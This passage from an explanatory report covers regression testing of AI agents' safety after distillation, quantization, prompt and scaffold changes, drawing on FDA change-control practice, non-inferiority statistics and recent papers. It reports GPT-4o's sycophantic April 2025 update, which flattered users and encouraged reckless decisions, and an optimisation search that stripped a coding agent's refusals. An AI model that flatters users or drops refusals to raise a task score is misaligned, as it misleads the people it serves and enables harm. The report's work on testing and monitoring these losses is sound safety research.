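A related problem is testing a version that the company never releases. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, repeated an allegation by another publication's sources that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. The allegation is unconfirmed, but companies could settle such questions by disclosing exact identifiers for the weights, system prompt, serving format and filters they tested, and for those that customers receive.

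### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach by letting manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get planned changes authorized in advance. A manufacturer would normally need a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If it includes a predetermined change control plan in its original application and the FDA authorizes the plan, it can make the changes described there without a new submission, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

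Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, a predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer decides whether a particular change qualifies, using criteria it set before it knew the results.

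The retailer could write a similar plan for quantization:

- **Permitted change:** any format from 4 to 8 bits, for weights or cache, with no further training.
- **Test:** the sealed suite of harmful requests and the suite of ordinary ones, run on the exact serving configuration that customers will use.
- **Pass:** harmful compliance and over-refusal both within their limits, and no new disclosures of another customer's data.
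- **Otherwise:** keep the old version and treat the new one as a new system.

Such a plan works for quantization because the possible changes are few and known. The FDA wants planned modifications to be specific enough to verify, and an open-ended scaffold search is not that specific. The retailer could still describe what the search may edit, as *Enmo Safety* does. A result outside those bounds would need a full assessment, however well it scored.

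The AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

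On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It first changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and then restored the previous model over about a day.

OpenAI published a detailed account of the update on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new reward reinforced some of the sycophancy.

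The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in a small trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. None of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy.

A trigger based on capability would probably not have helped, because the danger did not come from a new ability. Under the EU guidelines, the update was also part of the same model's lifecycle. More tests of the same kind would not have helped either. A useful re-assessment would have had to compare the old and new versions on sycophancy. For instance, testers could ask both versions the same factual question while posing as users with opposite opinions, and count how often each version changes its answer to agree. They could also describe a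 reckless plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and count how often each version encourages it, including late in a long conversation. Testers would have to score the answers by something other than user approval, since the training had just optimized for that.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good, and would add evaluations for sycophancy. The case supports testing more broadly and giving testers' doubts more weight. The case for re-certifying more often is less clear, since OpenAI did assess this update before releasing it.

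### A cheap test for every change

The main argument for thresholds is that a full assessment of dangerous capabilities takes a lot of resources. It can involve expert attackers, outside evaluators and laboratory studies, and no company could repeat all that for each of 20 candidate scaffolds. Assessing too often can also lower the quality of the assessments. Anthropic's 2024 policy extended the interval for assessing accumulated post-training improvements from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods.

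The size or cost of a change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. The AFlow search, for example, removed most of a coding agent's refusals without changing any model weights. Using general benchmarks to decide when to reassess a system would work little better.

The two considerations apply to different tests, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them. The developer can use capability thresholds to decide when to repeat the resource-intensive assessments, and can run the regression suite, which needs far fewer resources, after every change. If refusals drop, the developer investigates further, however small the change to the system was. OpenAI's light-touch evaluations and Google DeepMind's comparisons between versions could include such a suite, but both companies use them mainly to look for added capability or risk, not for a drop in refusals.

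The suite also needs a rule for passing. Finding no statistically significant increase in harm is not enough, because a small test will often miss a real increase. Medical researchers who want to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will accept, and require evidence that the true difference is smaller. Suppose the retailer sets the margin at two percentage points and tests both versions on 1,000 harmful requests. Responses to 20 requests change from safe to unsafe, and responses to 10 change from unsafe to safe. The measured rise in unsafe responses is one point, and with 95% confidence the true rise is below about 1.9, so the new version passes. Now suppose the retailer tests only 200 requests, and 4 responses become unsafe while 2 become safe. The measured rise is still one point, but the upper limit is about 3.0,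 so the new version fails even though the increase is far from statistically significant.

The remaining weakness is that the company making the change usually decides whether it matters. OpenAI's advisory group is internal, and its leadership can reject the group's advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports, though outside experts review some of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article by frontierrisk, criticizes that framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. It should write down its triggers and margins before the search begins and have someone outside the optimization team apply them, because knowing how much money the new version saves could sway the team's judgment of whether the change is large.

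## Several steps in a row: how small losses add up

A non-inferiority margin limits how much worse one change can make the agent. The retailer's margin was two percentage points, so it accepted a version that carried out one percentage point more of the harmful requests. If distillation, quantization, prompt compilation and scaffold tuning each add one point, all four pass, and the agent ends up carrying out 10% of harmful requests instead of 6%. Each test compares a version only with the one before it, so none measures the total increase.

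### Losses and errors both accumulate

If step i may raise the risk by at most εᵢ, the guarantee after n steps is only

R(fₙ) ≤ R(f₀) + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Ten steps that each let the agent get one percentage point worse can therefore add up to ten points, taking it from 6% to 16%. This is the worst case, since some steps may lower the risk. But every step allows another one-point increase, and if unsafe compliance raises the task score, the optimizer will tend to use that allowance.

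Other forms of invariant do not drift in this way. If every step preserves a structural rule, the rule still holds at the end. If no step causes a negative flip on the test cases, every case that was safe at the start is still safe at the end. An absolute limit applies only to the newest version, so earlier versions don't matter.

Error probabilities add up too. Suppose the retailer runs ten tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad version. The chance of at least one error is 50% if the errors never coincide, and about 40% if they are independent. To keep that chance within 5% however the errors overlap, each test may have only a 0.5% chance of error. This requires more data. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 528 cases with no failures at a 0.5% error probability, compared with 299 at 5%.

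A chain of comparisons can therefore give a much weaker result than one direct test. The original agent's 600 failures in 10,000 requests bound its risk at about 6.5%. Suppose that testing each of the four steps on 200 new requests finds no negative flips. If the five bounds share a total error probability of 10%, the final agent's risk is at most about 14%. Testing only the final agent on 200 requests, with 12 failures, gives a bound of 8.8% at the same error probability.

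For a pipeline that runs once, the simplest remedy is to certify the final system against a fixed standard. The number of earlier steps then doesn't matter, as long as none of them used the certification cases. The retailer can't tell from a failed test which step did the damage, so it should save every intermediate version. If the damage persists once it appears, the retailer can find the responsible step among ten in at most four tests by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the remaining range.

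### The same drift in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes using the same kind of margin to test a new drug against an established one when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In one of its illustrations, the new drug passes even though it is clearly worse than the old one, because the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies above zero but below the margin.

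If a slightly less effective drug becomes the standard treatment, the next drug has to match only that weaker standard. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, calls this gradual loss of effectiveness "bio-creep" and recommends basing non-inferiority margins partly on the original placebo-controlled data. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the first standard.

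Sloppy trials make the drift worse, because anything that makes the two groups look more alike makes an inferior drug more likely to pass. According to the same article, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Random errors by a judge have a similar effect on the retailer's tests, because they make a real rise in harm look smaller.

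The FDA guidance also warns that two drugs can perform alike because both work or because neither does. Likewise, once an agent has lost most of its refusals, a new version that refuses just as rarely will pass a comparison with the old one.

### Which earlier version to compare with

The obvious correction is to compare every new version with the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such policies for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. An update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and worsened neither by more than five percentage points.

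In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. Applied to the retailer's two safety measures, the pattern looks like this:

| Version | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 5% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 3.75% |
| 2 | 7.25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 9.75% | 5% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 7.5% |

Every version is acceptable compared with the one before, but versions 2 and 4 are worse than the original on both measures. In the simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version let both measures decline substantially. Comparing version 2 with the original would have stopped it.

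But comparing updates only with the original can also let losses through. In a second simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By the time the declines began, the software was so much better than the original that almost any update passed, and comparing only with the original performed worst of the policies. If the retailer's agent improves from 6% to 2%, later updates could take it back to 6% and still pass.

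Feng and colleagues therefore propose testing each candidate against every version approved so far. Their two policies that do this controlled the drift in the first simulation and protected most of the gains in the second. They were also sometimes stricter than necessary. In the second simulation, comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance because that policy tested at a more lenient error level. For the retailer's harmful-compliance rate, it would usually be enough to compare with the original and the safest approved version, since any candidate within the margin of the safest version is also within the margin of the others.

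### Statistical Gödel Machines: one error budget for every change

An agent that keeps revising its scaffold has no final version to certify. The retailer could certify each monthly release, but twelve tests a year, each with a 5% chance of error, would again give little assurance that all the results are right. The retailer needs an error budget that covers all future tests, without knowing how many there will be.

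A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a test that may occasionally be wrong. Each attempt to change the system works as follows:

1. The search proposes candidates and screens them on development data.
2. The software freezes one candidate and reserves a share αₖ of the error budget for this attempt, the k-th.
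3. It runs the candidate and the current version on fresh cases and records the differences in score.
4. It installs the candidate only if the test shows an improvement at error level αₖ. The reserved share is gone whatever the result.

If all the shares add up to at most δ, the probability of ever installing a candidate that is not an improvement is at most δ. This follows from adding the individual error probabilities. Later candidates may depend on earlier results, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. The candidates must also be unable to alter the test, the fresh cases or the record of the budget.

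One way to divide the budget δ is to give attempt k a share of αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)). Each share equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so the intermediate terms cancel when the shares are added, and the total after n attempts is δ − δ/(n + 1). This is below δ for any n. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The test can work like a series of bets. The software starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say 25%, on the candidate at every case. Its wealth grows by 25% if only the candidate succeeds, shrinks by 25% if only the current version succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better, the expected wealth cannot grow, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The software can therefore check after every case and stop once its wealth reaches that level. At α = 5%, the target is 20, which takes at least 14 wins. At the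 0.045% used for the tenth attempt, the target is 2,200, which takes at least 35 wins.

Small improvements become very hard to confirm. Wu and colleagues calculate that, for a modest true gain and at most 512 cases, their test would accept the candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. No valid test could exceed 14.6% at that stricter level with so few cases. Feng and colleagues described the same loss of power earlier. They limit it by returning the budget from old tests after a set number of rounds, but their guarantee then covers a moving window instead of the whole history.

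The evidence for sharing a budget over testing each candidate on fresh data is mixed. In a numerical computing task with 2,000 simulated series of changes, accepting candidates after a quick screening led to at least one bad change in 76.5% of the series. Fresh tests at 5% each reduced this to zero, as did the shared budget, at a slightly higher cost. In four synthetic settings, the shared budget cut the share of series with any non-improving change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the non-improving changes it prevented had no effect, and the systems ended up performing worse because the tests rejected more good changes.

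Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a real image classifier, with only two attempts. The first candidate was 11.9 points more accurate on fresh images, and the software installed it. The second had gained 0.4 points on development data, but on the fresh images it got 401 right that the current version got wrong, and 405 wrong that the current version got right, so the software kept the current version.

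Because this method accepts a change only if it is an improvement, it has no margin that could accumulate across steps. However, it guarantees improvement only in the score the developer chose. If the retailer's score is the share of ordinary requests completed, harmful compliance could climb from 6% to 40% without violating that guarantee. If the score is safety alone, a quantized model that is equally safe and much cheaper will fail because it is no safer than before. For such a step, the retailer needs one test for task performance or cost and a separate non-inferiority test for safety against fixed references, and both tests must draw on the budget.

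### The Two-Gate rule: gains on failures, little change elsewhere

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a rule that comes closer to combining the two. It applies to agents that rewrite their scaffolds while the model stays fixed. Such an agent usually tries to fix the tasks it failed, which can make it worse at tasks it used to handle well.

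Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. L is the average gain in reward on failed tasks, multiplied by Z, and D is the average size of the change in reward on the tasks that used to succeed. If J is the expected reward over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D

The inequality treats every change on the previously successful tasks as a loss. The rule then sets a gate for each quantity, using estimates from validation data (marked with hats):

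- The gain on failed tasks is large enough: L̂ ≥ τ.
- The change on previously successful tasks is small enough: D̂ ≤ δ.

The thresholds must also leave a positive margin after allowing for the estimation errors ε:

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Suppose the retailer's agent fails 40% of its tasks and a new scaffold fixes a quarter of those failures, so L = 0.10. If the allowed change δ is 0.05, the true gain is at least 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. With τ = 0.10 and estimation errors of 0.02 for L, 0.02 for Z and 0.03 for D, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.62 × 0.08, or about 0.03.

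These guaranteed gains add up over a series of updates:

J(final) − J(original) ≥ sum of Δ over all adopted updates

The inequality holds with probability at least one minus the sum of the individual updates' error probabilities, so this rule also needs an error budget.

A rising average could still hide large changes on individual tasks. Cai and colleagues bound the total size of those changes, counting gains and losses, by

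1 − J(original) + Σ (Z − τ + ε_L) + 2 Σ (1 − Z)(δ + ε_D)

where the sums run over the adopted updates. In the retailer's example, with a starting reward of 0.6, the bound is about 0.82 after one update and above 1 after two. The average change in reward between the original and final agents can never exceed 1, so the bound soon stops being informative about the comparison that matters here. There is a reason it is so loose. Each update redefines which tasks count as successful, so a task that the agent loses in one round belongs to the failed tasks in the next, and the second gate no longer protects it.

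The rule also has a performance ceiling. It can approve an update only while

J(current) < 1 − (1 − Z) · δ − ε_Σ

where ε_Σ collects the evaluation errors. If δ and ε_Σ are both 0.05 and the agent fails 5% of tasks, the ceiling is about 0.90. An agent with a reward of 0.95 is already above it, and the rule will reject even a perfect improvement, because the remaining gain is too small to cover the evaluation errors as well as the full loss that the second gate allows. Cai and colleagues offer a variant that subtracts the candidate's measured losses instead of the allowed change, which can approve improvements above this ceiling. Even then, the minimum number of test runs they prove necessary in the worst case doubles each time the remaining gap to a perfect score halves.

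In their experiment on programming tasks, three search methods produced 288 candidates. A related, cautious rule approved only two of them, using 48 validation tasks in each of four settings. On separate tasks, though, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target. That target allowed an average change of 0.50 on previously successful tasks and required a gain of only 0.05 on the failed ones. By the inequality above, meeting it guarantees an overall improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks.

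### What happens to refusals under the two gates

The Two-Gate rule protects refusals only if the reward gives credit for them. If the retailer's metric counts refusals as unresolved cases, a correct refusal is a failed task, and the first gate rewards the search when it turns that refusal into a completed request. Cai and colleagues show that if the reward differs from what the designer wants by at most e on any outcome, a guaranteed gain of γ shrinks to γ − 2e. If the metric gives a correct refusal 0 instead of 1, e is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

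Even a correct metric offers little protection if harmful requests are rare. A group that makes up a share w of the previously successful tasks can change by up to δ/w on average. If 5% of those tasks are requests the agent correctly refuses, and δ is 0.05, then δ/w is 1, so the agent could stop refusing altogether and still pass the second gate. Cai and colleagues suggest limiting the average change among the worst-affected tasks instead. A limit on the worst-affected 5% would protect every group at least that large, but estimating that average can take about 20 times as many cases. The retailer can get the same protection with fewer cases by running a separate set of harmful requests with its own limit.

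### Does the order of the steps matter?

Studies of model quality show that the damage a step does often depends on where it comes in the pipeline, which simply adding up losses ignores. In *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (2025) applied distillation, 4-bit quantization and pruning (removing the less important parts of a network) to a 3-billion-parameter model in all six orders. Every resulting model was the same size. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on quality and, separately, on how well they followed the prompt's instructions.

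| Order | Answer quality | Following the prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.67 | 3.4 |
| Prune, distill, quantize | 0.73 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Distill, prune, quantize | 0.64 | 0.48 | 5.6 |
| Prune, quantize, distill | 0.61 | 0.37 | 5.6 |
| Distill, quantize, prune | 0.15 | 0.13 | 53.4 |
| Quantize, distill, prune | 0.08 | 0.00 | 24.1 |
| Quantize, prune, distill | 0.06 | 0.00 | 34.5 |

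Three of the four orders that quantized before the last step ruined the model. In all four, the researchers had to restore higher precision for the later steps and then quantize again, so part of the damage comes from rounding twice. Chhawri and colleagues recommend the first order and credit it with strong instruction-following, although its score for following the prompt is less than half the original model's and lower than the scores of the next two orders. That score would matter to the retailer because its rule about other customers' accounts is an instruction in the prompt.

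In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose the general principle that the weaker change should come before the stronger one. Their experiments on language and image models support it, and they prove a version of it under simplifying assumptions, including that an error in one layer does not affect the errors in others. The order hardly matters when both steps are mild. When they combined quantization to between 5 and 9 bits with a pruning method that removed 5% of the individual weights, perplexity differed by less than 0.02 between the two orders. At 4 bits, perplexity was about 50 points higher when they quantized first.

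Both studies measured general quality, not safety. Perplexity is a poor guide to refusals, so the best order for quality may not be the best for safety.

### When two harmless steps do harm together

Small losses from separate steps could add up until the model stops refusing. Suppose the first word of a refusal scores 1.0 higher than the first word of a false damage claim in the original model. Distillation alone would reduce that lead by 0.6, and quantization alone would reduce it by 0.5. The model would still refuse after either step, but if the losses add, the claim would lead by 0.1 after both. Testing each step separately on the original model would find no negative flip. More generally, quantization can introduce new behavior, so testing the distilled model before quantization cannot replace testing it afterward.

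Shang and colleagues found a real case of hidden damage. Their two distilled students seemed equally safe until later training on school mathematics weakened one student's safety far more than the other's. Engineers who ran a regression test only before and after the mathematics training would have attributed the whole loss to that training.

Developers of reasoning models often add another step to the pipeline. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which is expensive, so developers train or instruct them to write less. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested several ways of doing this. Four of them, all applied to the model Qwen3-8B, gave these results:

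| Version | Harmful prompts answered safely (HarmBench) | Harmful agent tasks completed (AgentHarm) | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| L1, trained to control its length | 58.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| "Be concise." added to the system prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip, which leaves out less important words | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Trained to prefer short, good answers | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% |

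L1 made the model less safe on both tests while its multilingual accuracy rose, and TokenSkip mainly hurt multilingual accuracy. A pipeline with several such steps could therefore weaken a different property at each step, and an average score might change little. Even the two-word instruction lowered the HarmBench result by almost six points, though the model completed fewer harmful agent tasks.

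Zeng and colleagues trained the last version themselves on pairs of answers in which the shorter one was also better. This training shortened the model's reasoning on standard mathematics tests by 19.3%. The model's score on HarmBench fell by 3.8 points, or 15 of 400 prompts, which could be chance. The same training raised the safety score of another 8-billion-parameter model from 71.5% to 82.2%, so shorter reasoning does not have to be less safe. Zeng and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help a model notice a harmful request, but they did not test this. If they are right, shortening the reasoning would do more damage to a model whose refusals an earlier step had already weakened.

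Neither these studies nor the earlier ones on single steps measured safety across distillation, quantization, prompt compilation and scaffold tuning on the same system, so it is unclear whether the losses from the four steps usually add up, cancel or compound. Researchers could find out by building all 16 combinations of the steps, from the original agent to the one with all four, and running the same harmful and harmless requests on each. With the retailer's 400 requests and five runs per request, that would take 32,000 runs, fewer than it would take to run the full suite on 20 candidate scaffolds.
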